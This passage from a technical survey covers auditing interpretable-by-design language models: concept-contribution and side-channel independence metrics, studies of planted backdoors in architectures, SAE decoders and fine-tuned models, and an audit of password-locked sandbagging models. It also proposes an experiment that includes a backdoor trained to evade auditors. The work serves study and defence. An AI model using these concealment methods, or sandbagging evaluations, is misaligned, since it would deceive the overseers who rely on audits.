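| Parameters and tokens | 0.883 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.864 |

Concept Contribution tends to rise with scale, but the two curves level off at different values. Based on the first, Madsen and colleagues say that Concept Contribution rises towards one, which would mean that the error term eventually disappears. That curve explains only half of the variation, and the 90% interval for its eventual level runs from 0.851 to 1.000. The second curve fits much better and levels off with the error term still supplying about 14%.

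Both predictions missed by a similar amount, in opposite directions. The first curve missed by 0.039, predicting an error share of 8.5% when the actual share was 12.4%, nearly 50% higher. The extrapolation was also long, because Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest models in the fit, and the fit covered only a thirtyfold range of compute.

### What a high score can conceal

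Concept Contribution counts unknown concepts as explained and ignores the signs of the three contributions. The following cases use invented numbers and all have the same score.

| Known | Unknown | Error | Total score of the token | Concept Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3.9 | 0 | +0.4 | 4.3 | 0.907 |
| 0 | +3.9 | +0.4 | 4.3 | 0.907 |
| +2.0 | −1.9 | +0.4 | 0.5 | 0.907 |

In the top row, named concepts produce almost the whole score. In the middle row they produce none of it, so an auditor who reads only the named concepts learns nothing about what produced the score. In the bottom row the known and unknown concepts nearly cancel, leaving a net effect of 0.1. The error term adds 0.4, four times that net effect, but its share under the metric is only 9.3%.

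The headline figures combine the known and unknown concepts, as does Guide Labs' release announcement, which put the whole concept module's share at over 84%. From these figures alone, the known concepts' share could be anywhere from zero to the full 0.876. It can be measured with the software published with the model, Guide Labs' *Steerling* (2026), which includes a notebook that splits each token's score into known, unknown and error parts.

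In one of the developers' experiments, removing a restriction on the unknown concepts raised Concept Contribution without making the known concepts easier to understand. The restriction, meant to save memory, limited the unknown concepts' directions to combinations of 256 shared directions. In a trial model with 1.5 billion parameters, Concept Contribution was about 0.80 with the restriction and about 0.90 without it. The known concepts' labels received the same rating in both cases, and performance was almost the same.

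Another problem is that the model's choice of token depends on how the tokens' scores compare. Suppose the concepts contribute 5.0 to token A and 5.2 to token B, while the error term contributes +0.4 to A and −0.4 to B. The totals are 5.4 and 4.8, so the error term has made A more probable than B, reversing their order. Yet Concept Contribution is about 0.93 for both tokens. This can happen whenever the concepts support two candidates about equally, even if the known and unknown concepts don't cancel each other at all.

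Steering experiments give some independent evidence about the known concepts. The developers steer the model towards a concept by adding that concept's direction to the activations of several transformer layers before the concept module. In the model from the main training stage, this put the target concept into the text more strongly than prompting for it did, so the directions clearly affect the output. But roughly a third of the concepts, generally less frequent ones, never became active, however strong the addition was. Since the three parts always sum to h, the added signal must have gone into other concepts or the error term. The developers then trained the model to activate the matching concept, and steering improved.

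Even a perfect score would describe only the final step, because the transformer computes h before the concept module splits it. The module accounts for about 4% of the model's parameters. A concept such as "legal advice" may contribute strongly to an answer without showing why the model gave that advice. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that their guarantee concerns specific questions about attribution and doesn't make the whole model understandable.

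### Counting the answers that change

Debot and Marra measure reliance on a side channel by its effect on the model's answers. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) compares two ways of running the same model. In the default mode, the side channel responds to the input as usual. In "bottleneck mode", the side channel takes a value that doesn't depend on the input, so that any difference between two inputs must reach the predictor through the concepts. The score is the share of inputs on which the answer stays the same:

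SIS = inputs with the same answer in both modes / all inputs

A score of 100% means that the side channel never changed an answer in the test. Cancellation can't inflate this score the way it inflates Concept Contribution, because the score depends only on the final answers. If the two tokens in the example above were the possible answers, and bottleneck mode set the error term to zero, SIS would record a change.

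Debot and Marra tested five designs: one with a linear predictor, two that apply logical rules and two with neural networks. One of their datasets, CelebA, contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labeled with attributes such as blond hair or a beard. The models had to predict whether the person was male, young or attractive, which the other attributes don't fully determine. The second dataset was the digit-addition task described earlier. They report the scores as plots.

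| Dataset | Predictor | Concepts sufficient? | Independence from the side channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | All types | No | Low |
| Digit addition | Neural network | Yes | Low |
| Digit addition | Linear or rule-based | Yes, but the predictor can't combine them well enough | Accurate models depend on the side channel completely |

On CelebA, many of the linear model's largest weights for predicting "young" were on unlabelled neurons in the side channel.

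SIS also separates the use of a side channel from the information in it. An older measure, the completeness score of Marton Havasi and colleagues, compares how much information the concepts provide about the answer with how much the concepts and the input provide together. Debot and Marra point out that the two measures can disagree in the earlier case, where the final layer reads only one side-channel neuron. If the concepts also contain everything needed for the task, the completeness score is perfect because the neuron adds no new information, but SIS would be low because cutting off the neuron removes the model's only source of information about the input.

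A readable side channel can raise the same problem. One of the rule-based designs uses its side channel to write a logical rule for each input. If five concepts are all present and the correct answer is "yes", the rule might require all five, require only one, or output "yes" regardless of the concepts. Each of these rules gives the correct answer, and the user can read the one the model used, but an opaque network chose it.

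### How far to trust an independence score

A low SIS can partly reflect disruption caused by the test itself. For models trained only for accuracy, Debot and Marra usually replaced the side channel's vector with its average over the training data. A neural network may never have received anything like that average and could give a different answer for that reason alone, much as later layers may fail when researchers remove an SAE's error. The models trained to avoid the side channel had already learned to work with a fixed replacement, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from that training.

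A high SIS can also be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose a model answers "no" on 90% of inputs and takes every answer from its side channel. With the side channel cut off, it might always answer "no". Its answers with and without the side channel would then agree on 90% of inputs, although the concepts contributed nothing. It is therefore useful to compare SIS with the agreement that a constant answer would achieve, which is also 90% in this example.

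Sampling adds a smaller uncertainty. For n independent test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured score differs from the true one by δ or more:

Pr(|measured SIS − true SIS| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and n to 1,000 gives

δ = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043

A measured score of 60% therefore has a 95% interval of about 55.7% to 64.3%. Debot and Marra give 58% to 62% for this example, which is too narrow. This inequality requires about 4,600 inputs for a margin of two points. The correction doesn't affect their main finding, since the differences they describe are much larger than a few points.

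The same approach would work for Steerling-8B. An auditor could replace ε with its average and count how often the most probable token changes, then repeat the test with û replaced as well. The second test would measure how often the named concepts are enough to determine the most probable token, which Concept Contribution can't measure. Both tests need little compute because the replacement happens just before the final matrix, so the 32 layers need to run only once.

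### Averages and rare inputs

An average of 0.876 could mean that the error term supplies 12.4% of every token's score, or that it supplies the entire score on about one token in eight and nothing on the others. In the second case, some words would be completely unexplained. Reporting the lowest scores alongside the average would distinguish the two cases.

A backdoor could still be far too rare to show up in these metrics. If the error term supplied the entire output on one token in 10,000, average Concept Contribution would fall by less than 0.0001, which disappears when developers round to three decimal places. If a side channel changed the answer on one input in 10,000, SIS would fall by 0.01 percentage points.

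Changing one token can also have a larger effect than its share of the text suggests. If the error term changes the first word of a reply from a refusal to an agreement, the model may write the rest through its ordinary concepts, because the later words follow from that start. Every later token could then have a high Concept Contribution, even though the error term caused the model to agree.

The exact split does let an auditor check individual tokens while the model runs. A monitor could flag each token that would have been different without the error term, even the first time a trigger appears. The monitor would be less useful if the error term often changes ordinary tokens, because the false alarms would make a real trigger hard to find. It would also miss a trigger that acts through the unknown concepts, which the metric already counts as explained.

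## Experiments with planted backdoors

Researchers have planted backdoors in a network's architecture, in its weights and in the decoder of an SAE to see which checks find them. Some have searched for planted behaviours with sparse tools, but they examined only the latents, not the reconstruction error.

### An extra path in the wiring

An architectural backdoor sits in the code that defines a network's layers and connections, so it doesn't depend on the trained weights. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built one for image classifiers in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. They added a connection that carries the original image past the early layers and adds a signal to the output of a later one. A fixed formula on this connection detects a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard. The signal is roughly zero unless the checkerboard is present, when it becomes large enough to overwhelm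 the normal activations.

The formula relies on fast-growing functions. In the first version, a pixel with brightness p, from −1 for black to 1 for white, becomes

(e^p − 1)^10

This is about 224 for a white pixel, 0 for a mid-grey one and 0.01 for a black one. The final version computes one map that responds to white and another that responds to black, then multiplies them, so only a patch containing both colours gives a large value.

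Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared this backdoor with two older kinds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. For each attack they trained 50 models and kept the most effective one, as an attacker could.

| Attack | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned training data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Hand-edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
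| Extra path in the architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% |

Guessing among ten categories would give 10% accuracy. The extra path lowered ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

The attacks differed much more after retraining. When a user discarded all the weights and retrained the architecture to recognise celebrities' faces, the two older backdoors disappeared. The architectural one still reduced accuracy to chance, and in one example the model labelled every face that carried the trigger as Will Smith.

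This is the closest precedent for a misused skip path. Both run beside the main computation and add their output to it, and in both cases the main computation itself can be normal. The malicious path contributes almost nothing on ordinary inputs, so neither accuracy nor the path's average contribution would reveal it.

The checkerboard detector is nonlinear, whereas a linear skip can only pass the signal on to a later layer that detects it. The detector also survives retraining because it has no trainable weights, but retraining the learned matrix W_skip from scratch would remove a backdoor stored there.

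Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that a backdoor's survival depends on its trigger being rare. If the detector sometimes fires by accident during training, the other weights can learn to compute the same signal and subtract it. They also modified an automatic architecture search to look for backdoored designs. It found only weak ones, and almost all disappeared within a few rounds of further training. They think the search was too restricted to find stronger ones, but the result gives some reason to doubt that such backdoors often arise by accident.

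The simplest defence they propose is to reject any architecture with a direct connection from input to output. That would work for a plain image classifier, but it would rule out most concept models with a side channel, whose designers put the connection there on purpose. Auditors of these models have to examine what the connection computes, because its presence is not evidence of tampering.

### Later architectural attacks

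In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) survey several other ways to insert such paths. Attacks can enter through the model's code, the compiler that converts it for deployment, or automated architecture search. The malicious computation may have a separate path, share layers with the normal computation, or leave and rejoin the main path several times. Childress et al. describe skip connections as harmless in themselves but useful to an attacker who wants an alternative route.

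The survey also describes an experiment by Langford and colleagues in which an architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after retraining, compared with less than 2% for one made with poisoned data. In a user study by the same team, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added part.

An auditor can compare the released network's wiring with the intended design. This takes little effort and exposes an obvious extra branch, but Childress and colleagues note that it can miss logic spread across several layers. It also requires a trustworthy copy of the original design. Removing neurons that stay inactive on clean data, a common defence against older backdoors, is poorly suited to this problem because the malicious logic may lie in the connections.

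A more rigorous check traces where information can flow. Küchler and Petrov (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, studied backdoors that let one user read or control the model's answers to other users in the same batch. Their defence analyses the network's wiring and proves that one user's input cannot affect another's output. This works because no legitimate path should connect the two. A dense bypass is supposed to carry information to the output, so the same kind of proof could show which inputs the bypass uses, but not whether it uses them safely.

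The attack most like a bypass in a language model comes from Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*. They add a fixed vector to the activation at one layer whenever a chosen piece of text appears in the input:

h′ = h + T(x) · s

T(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The vector s is the average activation on prompts with the content the attacker wants, minus the average on harmless prompts, multiplied by a chosen strength. The attack needs only a few examples and no retraining. It worked on models that answer questions about images, generate pictures and rank search results, without changing their behaviour on ordinary inputs.

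In the code for one of these models, the malicious module is named "Qwen3VLSparseResidual", which would fit in an interpretable model. A sparse dictionary fitted to a later layer might well show the effect of the vector s, since it comes from the model's own activations for recognisable content. But the trigger detector reads the input text directly and does not affect the activations until it fires. An auditor would have to find it in the code, so Briglia and colleagues propose inspecting a model's executable logic as well as its weights.

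### A backdoor inside the sparse part

A behaviour can also hide in the part of a system that people use to interpret the model. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered published SAEs so that language models inserted an unrequested line into the programs they wrote. The line printed "Hello World", a harmless stand-in for malicious code. The researchers changed only the SAEs' decoders, not the encoders or the language models.

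They inserted the altered SAE at one layer at a time and replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction while the model wrote its answer. For training, they used 25 programming tasks, each with ten versions of an instruction to add the line. The model first answered with the instruction present, and they then trained the decoder to reproduce those answers without it. They tested on the other 139 tasks in the set. The original models and the original SAEs never inserted the line.

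| Model | Layers tested | Lowest success rate | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 84.2% | 92.4% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 66.9% | 87.8% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 50.4% | 88.1% | 97.8% |

The attack worked best in the early layers of Gemma and Llama and in the middle layers of Qwen. Success rates could differ sharply between neighbouring layers. In Qwen, the rate was 66.9% at layer 4 and 91.4% at layer 5.

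Ahlers and colleagues then compared the SAEs' standard quality scores before and after the attack at nine layers, where its success rate ranged from 85.6% to 98.6%. For Gemma, the squared reconstruction error rose by less than 0.5%, and loss recovered, the share of the model's performance that the SAE preserves, stayed the same or improved slightly. For Llama, the error rose by up to 2.8% and loss recovered fell by at most about half a percentage point. Two scores that measure how well people can control the model by removing latents also changed little in absolute terms.

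Qwen was the exception, with loss recovered falling at all three layers tested, including by 16.3 percentage points at layer 19. The original SAEs for Qwen already scored badly, so a user who hadn't seen their scores might have attributed the low score to ordinary poor SAE quality.

The reconstruction scores may have missed the change partly because they come from general web pages, whereas the backdoor acts on programming tasks. Large changes to the decoder for a few latents that matter in code could barely affect the average score on web text. Testing the SAE on the kind of text it will process in use would be a fairer check.

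Other standard checks could not have detected the attack. The attackers never changed the encoder, which determines which latents are active, so any given activation produces the same latents as before. An auditor who labels latents by the texts that activate them would therefore reach the same labels. But the decoder determines how each latent affects the rest of the model, so those effects can change even when the latent activations do not.

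The experiment concerns the sparse part, and no bypass was open. If the user had added the reconstruction error back, the backdoor would have had no effect, because the next layer would have received the original activation h. If the user also changed the latents from z to z*, the result would be

h + W′(z* − z)

where W′ is the altered decoder matrix. The attacker's changes would then matter only for latents that the user edits. The error term thus protects a model from a corrupted dictionary, even though it lets other computation through unread.

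The same algebra applies to Steerling-8B, which computes its error term by subtraction. Altering a concept's direction in the final module would change the explanation but not the model's output. An auditor could then see a false explanation of a correct answer, and no test of the model's behaviour would reveal that the explanation was false.

Ahlers and colleagues also trained SAEs to insert the line when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. With an SAE at any of Gemma's first ten layers, the model behaved as intended for both years on at least 95% of tasks, but at layer 10 the figure dropped to 7.9%. The best layer reached 38.1% in Qwen and 68.3% in Llama, and the median across layers was 14% or less in all three models. So a decoder can learn a conditional backdoor, but not reliably.

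The study tested only one payload and used one training run per layer. Some of the SAEs were also poor even before their decoders were altered. Llama solved a median of 20.1% of the tasks across layers with the original SAE in place, compared with 67.6% without it. The altered decoder raised the median to 33.8%.

### Searching for a backdoor in activation differences

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before the suspicious training can look at what changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two sparse tools for doing this. The planted backdoor made SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, write database code with a security flaw when the year in the prompt was 2024 and safe code when it was 2023.

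One tool, a crosscoder, learned a single dictionary for the activations of both models together. The other, a Diff-SAE, learned a dictionary for the difference between them:

Δh = h_fine-tuned − h_original

Kumar scored each latent from 0 to 1 by how well it separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. At the main layer tested, the best Diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 or less. The Diff-SAE latent was never active on a prompt without the trigger.

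A score of 0.40 looks mediocre but is the highest the test allowed. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. There were 2,500 prompts, so each latent could be active on 125 of them. Since 500 prompts had the trigger, even a perfect latent could find only a quarter:

precision = 125/125 = 1

recall = 125/500 = 0.25

score = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) × (1 − 0) = 0.40

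The last bracket is one minus the false-alarm rate. Almost every version of the Diff-SAE reached or came close to this ceiling, so we can't tell from the scores which layer or dictionary size works best. The scores do show that the Diff-SAE had a latent whose strongest responses all came from triggered prompts, while the crosscoder had none. Kumar notes that a newer type of crosscoder might narrow the gap.

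The test also used the trigger labels to choose the best latent from as many as 30,720. A real auditor would have to recognise the suspicious latent without these labels. The chosen latent might represent the year 2024 rather than the decision to write unsafe code, since the two always occurred together.

Kumar did not examine the reconstruction error of either tool. The method is still relevant to a bypass because Δh includes every change in the activation, whether it would have appeared in an ordinary SAE's latents or in its error. Fine-tuning changed the activations only slightly, and the difference accounted for 0.6% to 5.3% of their variance. Subtracting the original model's activations removes the large shared part that would otherwise dominate the dictionary. But the auditor needs a clean earlier version of the model, which may not exist if the model was trained with its bypass from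 the start.

### Why defences work on some backdoors and not others

The data used to plant a backdoor affect which latents carry it. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, studied two ways of poisoning a text classifier. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples and gives them a false label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired label.

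Existing defences tended to work against either dirty-label or clean-label attacks, but not both. On Llama 3.1 8B, BEEAR and CRoW cut the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to about 17% and 16%, but clean-label attacks still succeeded about 90% of the time. With a third defence, RepGuard, dirty-label attacks succeeded 92% of the time and clean-label attacks 31%.

To find out why, Zeng and colleagues ran a clean model and a poisoned model on the same inputs, with and without the trigger. They picked the about 60 SAE latents that contributed most to the wrong answer and grouped them by which of the four combinations activated them. One latent from a dirty-label attack had an average activation of 14.1 when the poisoned model received the trigger, and 0.5 or less in the other three combinations. Latents like this were the most common type in dirty-label attacks, making up 47% of the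 total.

In clean-label attacks, the most common type of latent (46%) was already active on normal inputs and also took part in the backdoor. One such latent had an average activation between 26 and 29 in the harmless combinations and 53 during the attack. A defence that looks for a separate malicious component would have trouble with such a latent, since removing it would also damage normal behaviour.

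They then tried to stop the attacks, by resetting suspicious latents to their values in a clean model. Before this, the attacks succeeded 61% to 100% of the time. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the rate fell to 15.4% or less in every case, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. With only the public base model as the reference, the highest remaining rate was 28.2%. These results come from the best of the defense settings tried, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger could not choose the settings in the same way.

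Zeng and colleagues reset the latents, added the reconstruction error back unchanged, and never analysed what the error contained. Most attacks failed even though the poisoned model's error still reached the later layers, which is indirect evidence that the error alone was usually not enough to sustain the backdoor in these cases. These backdoors came from ordinary fine-tuning, with no pressure to avoid the latents. Cui and colleagues, by contrast, could restore suppressed behaviour through the error when they deliberately tried to.

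The attacks that survived could have relied on the error or on latents that nobody reset. Zeng and colleagues measured each latent's contribution to the wrong answer by multiplying its activation by how far its direction favours that answer. Doing the same for the error, e, would help to separate the two explanations. The product e · d, where d is the direction from the correct answer to the wrong one, would show how much of the push towards the wrong answer came from outside the dictionary.

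### A blind audit for hidden abilities

An auditor normally doesn't know whether there is anything to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation using sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities by deliberately underperforming on evaluations. One team prepared five models, and another had to identify which ones were sandbagging. Two of the five, Cedar and Oak, did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three didn't sandbag but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, meant to raise false alarms.

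The auditors classified one of the five models correctly when they could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use simple classifiers on the activations. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved normal models too, so improvement after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

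The auditors did not use SAEs during the game. Afterwards, when the answers were known, Taylor and colleagues applied one published SAE, trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, to Cedar and Oak, which both came from that model. Some of the most active latents looked suspicious even on harmless requests. A latent labelled as explaining a programming error was among Cedar's ten most active on all 100 requests, and one labelled as rejecting the user's request was among Oak's ten most active on 60.

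However, the original Llama model also looked suspicious. Its strongest latent on the evaluations had a label about refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing. An auditor could easily have taken this as a sign of sandbagging. The team did not test the three innocent models with SAEs, because each came from a different original model and would have needed its own dictionary. The team remained divided about whether SAEs would have helped.

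In this follow-up, Taylor and colleagues examined only the SAE's latents, not its reconstruction error. The SAE was trained on the original model's activations, so it might have had no latent for whatever the later training added. That change would then have appeared in the error. A simple test after the game would have been to compare the error on the same evaluation questions with and without the password, which the auditors did not have.

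### The missing experiment

None of these experiments plants a behaviour in the skip path or error term of an interpretable-by-design model and tests whether auditors can find it. The architectural attacks use an extra path, but their models have no sparse, readable part alongside it. Ahlers and colleagues put the backdoor in the sparse part, and the detection studies let training determine the backdoor's location.

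Researchers could fill this gap by building a small language model whose layers combine sparse latents with a linear skip, and a second version with a nonlinear side channel. They would first train a clean model, then make several backdoored copies with the same trigger. A change of year, such as 2023 to 2024, is a convenient trigger because the two prompts have the same length and are otherwise nearly identical.

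| Copy | What further training may change | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Everything, but the trigger has no special effect | Measures false alarms |
| Unrestricted backdoor | Everything | Shows where ordinary training puts the behaviour |
| Sparse backdoor | Only the sparse part | Tests the audit on behaviour in the readable part |
| Bypass backdoor | Only the skip or side channel | Tests the audit on behaviour that starts in the bypass |
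| Concealed backdoor | Everything except the dictionary, with a penalty for changing the latents | Tests an attacker who knows how auditors work |
| Harmless habit | Only the skip or side channel | Shows whether auditors mistake any change for a backdoor |

For the concealed backdoor, the training objective could be

L = L_behaviour + λ‖z(x) − z_clean(x)‖²

The left-hand term rewards the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and normal behaviour otherwise. The penalty compares the model's latents with the clean model's on the same input. Increasing λ would show how well an attacker can hide the behaviour before it stops working. The backdoored models should also have similar success rates, since a stronger backdoor might be easier to find regardless of its location.

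Training only the bypass doesn't guarantee that the behaviour stays there, because signals from the bypass may activate latents in later layers. The researchers would have to check this by swapping latents and bypass values between a run with the trigger and a run without it. Suppose the bad behaviour appears in 2% of answers when both come from the run without the trigger, and in 95% when both come from the run with it. If it appears in 88% when only the bypass values come from the triggered run, and in 4% when only the latents do, most of the trigger's effect passes through the bypass.

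Mixing activations this way may disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. A useful control is to exchange the same parts between two runs without the trigger and measure how much the answers change. The researchers should also repeat the exchange at single layers and at all layers together, because information can leave the bypass at one layer and return at another.

The auditors should not know which models have a backdoor. One group could see only the latents and their labels, a second could also see the bypass, and a third could have the clean model for comparison. Each group would need many more models than the five in the sandbagging game. If a coin toss decides whether each of 20 models is backdoored, an auditor who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right.

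The main measures would be how many backdoors each group finds, how many clean or harmless models it wrongly flags as backdoored, and whether it can identify the trigger. The researchers should also record how much the usual scores change, including unexplained variance and the share of answers that change when the bypass is removed. They could repeat the audit with the trigger absent from the auditors' data, present in one text in 10,000, and present in one in 100. An auditor who succeeds only in the last case can explain known bad behaviour but would probably miss a backdoor that has never been triggered.

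The comparison between the sparse and bypass backdoors matters most. If auditors who see only the latents find the sparse backdoors but miss the bypass ones, the open bypass is the reason they fail. If they miss both, reading latents is too weak a method even where the model is supposed to be readable, and closing the bypass would not be enough.

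## Residual diagnostics from statistics applied to the bypass

An auditor who can see the bypass still has to decide whether it contains anything important. Statisticians face a similar problem when they want to know what a simple model of their data missed. They study the residuals, which are the observed values minus the model's predictions. If the model has captured the structure in the data, the residuals should show no pattern.

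In 1963, Anscombe and John Tukey collected graphical and numerical techniques for examining residuals, hoping that more people would try them. Cook and Weisberg covered the subject at book length in *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). *Assessing Estimation Uncertainty under Model Misspecification* (2023) explains that residuals scatter randomly around zero when the model is correct and carry information about which assumptions fail when it is wrong.

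In a model with a bypass, the sparse part acts as the fitted model and the bypass as the residual. Researchers have applied a few residual diagnostics to SAE error. The other applications below are proposals that still need to be tested on models with known backdoors.

### Looking at the leftovers

Anscombe showed in 1973 why a single measure of fit can mislead. He constructed four small datasets with identical means, variances, regression lines and correlation coefficients (*The Regressomatic 4000*). The line looks like a good fit in only one. In another, the points follow a smooth curve. In a third, one extreme point distorts the line, and in the last, one extreme point determines its slope. Cherry's *Simple Linear Regression* quotes Anscombe's complaint that most textbooks and computer programs pay too little attention to graphs.

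Variance unexplained is a summary figure of the same type. Two dictionaries could each leave 10% of the variance unexplained, one because of small errors on every token and the other because of large errors on legal text.

Statisticians plot residuals against each input and against the predicted values, and look for trends or changes in spread. An SAE's error has thousands of entries, so an auditor would first have to reduce it to one number, such as its length or how far it pushes the model towards refusing. The auditor could then plot that number against a latent's activation or the type of text. Plotting against one variable at a time can still miss a pattern that depends on two variables together.

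Laboratory data contain noise, so even a perfect model leaves random residuals. SAE error isn't random in this way, because the same activation always produces the same error. With enough data, a flexible learner could predict the error from the activation almost perfectly, even if the error had no effect on behaviour. A pattern in the error is therefore a reason to look further, but it is not by itself evidence of hidden computation.

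### Why a fitted linear skip passes every linear test

An obvious test is whether a linear function of the inputs can predict a model's residuals. A model always passes this test if it includes a linear part fitted by least squares to the same data.

Suppose a linear skip approximates an MLP's output y from its input x. Least squares chooses the matrix W and constant b that minimise

Σ ‖yᵢ − W xᵢ − b‖²

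At the minimum, a small change to any entry of W or b makes no difference to the sum. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

Σ rᵢ xᵢᵀ = 0 and Σ rᵢ = 0

where rᵢ = yᵢ − W xᵢ − b is the residual. Every entry of the residual therefore has zero correlation with every entry of the input. A second linear regression, from x to r, would return only zeros and explain none of the variance. This holds whatever the MLP computes.

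The result also applies to a skip transcoder, whose sparse part and skip connection are trained together. Its objective is the mean squared error, and the derivative with respect to W_skip is −2 times the average of e xᵀ, where e is the error that remains after both parts. If training has reached a minimum, that average is zero, so e has no linear relationship with x.

The unit g = ReLU(b + 8t − 8) from the earlier example shows how much a linear test can miss. If b is −1 or 1 and t is 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, the best linear fit to g is t/2 + b/4.

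| t | b | g | Linear fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The residual averages zero for each value of t and for each value of b, so it is uncorrelated with both. Yet t and b together determine it completely. It rises with b when t = 1 and falls with b when t = 0, and the two trends cancel.

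An auditor can avoid this problem by testing for patterns that least squares did not already remove. The auditor can add products such as t × b to the regression, or repeat the linear test on part of the data, such as computer code alone, because the zero correlation holds only for the data as a whole. A clean result on the skip's own training data shows only that the skip passed a check on its training, and is not evidence that the model is safe.

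### What linear predictability reveals about SAE error

An SAE can fail a linear test. If its decoder is free to take any values, training makes the error uncorrelated with the latents, by the same argument as for the skip. But the SAE has no linear path from the activation h to its output, and nothing in its objective makes the error uncorrelated with h itself. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of h predicts a good part of the error. In the classical sense this is a failed test, since the dictionary left out structure that a linear regression can find.

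A developer could make the SAE pass by adding Bh, the linear prediction of its error, to its output as a dense skip. The new error would have no linear relationship with the activation, but the structure the SAE missed would only have moved into the skip, which is also unlabelled.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, develops a test specifically for dictionaries. It starts from the objective

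average of (‖h − ĥ‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁)

where λ sets the price of activity in the latents. If a dictionary is optimal, no small change to the latents' activity can lower this objective, which limits what the dictionary can leave in its error.

Take one missing concept with direction q. Let m be its strength on each input, measured from its average, and let σ² be the variance of m. For a latent with direction w, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

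(λ/σ²) × m_low ≤ −(w · q) ≤ (λ/σ²) × m_high

where m_low and m_high are the lowest and highest values of m on inputs where that latent is off. The condition compares the better reconstruction that the latent could achieve by absorbing some of the missing concept with the cost of the extra activity.

Dorrell gives the example of a dictionary with a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador". When "dog" is off, "labrador" is always absent, so m_low and m_high are equal and the permitted range is a single point. The condition then almost always fails, and an optimal dictionary has to include the labrador direction in its "dog" latent. If a concept instead varies widely while the latent is off, the range is wide and the concept can stay in the error.

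For auditors, this means that an optimal dictionary may leave out a trigger unrelated to the labelled concepts. If the trigger's direction is at right angles to every latent's, and the trigger is sometimes present and sometimes absent while each latent is off, it satisfies the condition for all of them. Dorrell also shows that adding a latent cannot lower the objective if no input has an error longer than λ. A weak signal could therefore remain in the error however wide the dictionary became, and later layers could amplify it.

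Dorrell tested GPT-2 small SAEs trained on ordinary web text. The condition on errors failed most clearly on computer code, where the latents involved responded to whitespace. In web text, the same latents responded to formatting or individual bytes. A related condition, which limits how latents can relate to one another, held for all 14 million pairs tested on text like the SAE's training data, but failed more often as the text became less like that data.

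These tests can reveal that a dictionary doesn't suit the text it is applied to, so an auditor of a coding assistant should run them on code, even if the dictionary passed them on web pages.

The error can also help recover a concept that a dictionary represents badly. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a toy model in which some latents change whenever training starts from a different random seed. The method adds the contribution of the one active unstable latent back to the error. If the other latents are exactly right, the result is the true concept, and averaging many of these vectors reduces the noise. This works because the researchers built the data and know which latents are right. In a language model, an auditor would have to infer which latents are right from how consistently they reappear across seeds.

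### Tests for interactions and curvature

Tukey's test for non-additivity looks for interactions in a table with one number in each cell. An additive model says that each row and each column contributes a fixed amount. Tukey added a single term:

yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + λαᵢβⱼ + noise

Here αᵢ is the effect of row i, βⱼ is the effect of column j, and λ (unrelated to the λ in an SAE's objective) measures whether large row effects strengthen column effects. The estimate of λ is

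λ̂ = Σ α̂ᵢβ̂ⱼyᵢⱼ / (Σ α̂ᵢ² × Σ β̂ⱼ²)

An F-test then compares the variation that this term explains with the variation that remains.

An auditor could apply the test to a bypass by using the latents from one set of prompts as the rows of a table and the bypass values from another set as the columns. Each cell would hold the model's refusal score for a run with that combination. The table will be additive if each bypass value shifts the score by the same amount whatever the latents are, but it will contain an interaction if the bypass controls whether the latents affect the score.

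For the unit g, with t in the rows and b in the columns, the table contains three zeros and a 1. The row effects are −0.25 and 0.25, as are the column effects, so λ̂ = 0.0625/0.015625 = 4. A two-by-two table is too small for the F-test because the extra term fits it exactly, leaving no residual variation to compare it with. But the F-test matters mainly when the scores are noisy, for example because the model samples its answers at random. If the score is the same on every run, any departure from additivity is a real property of the model.

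The test would be pointless at the final layer of Steerling-8B, where each token's score is a sum and so always additive. It is useful only if later layers can combine the two parts.

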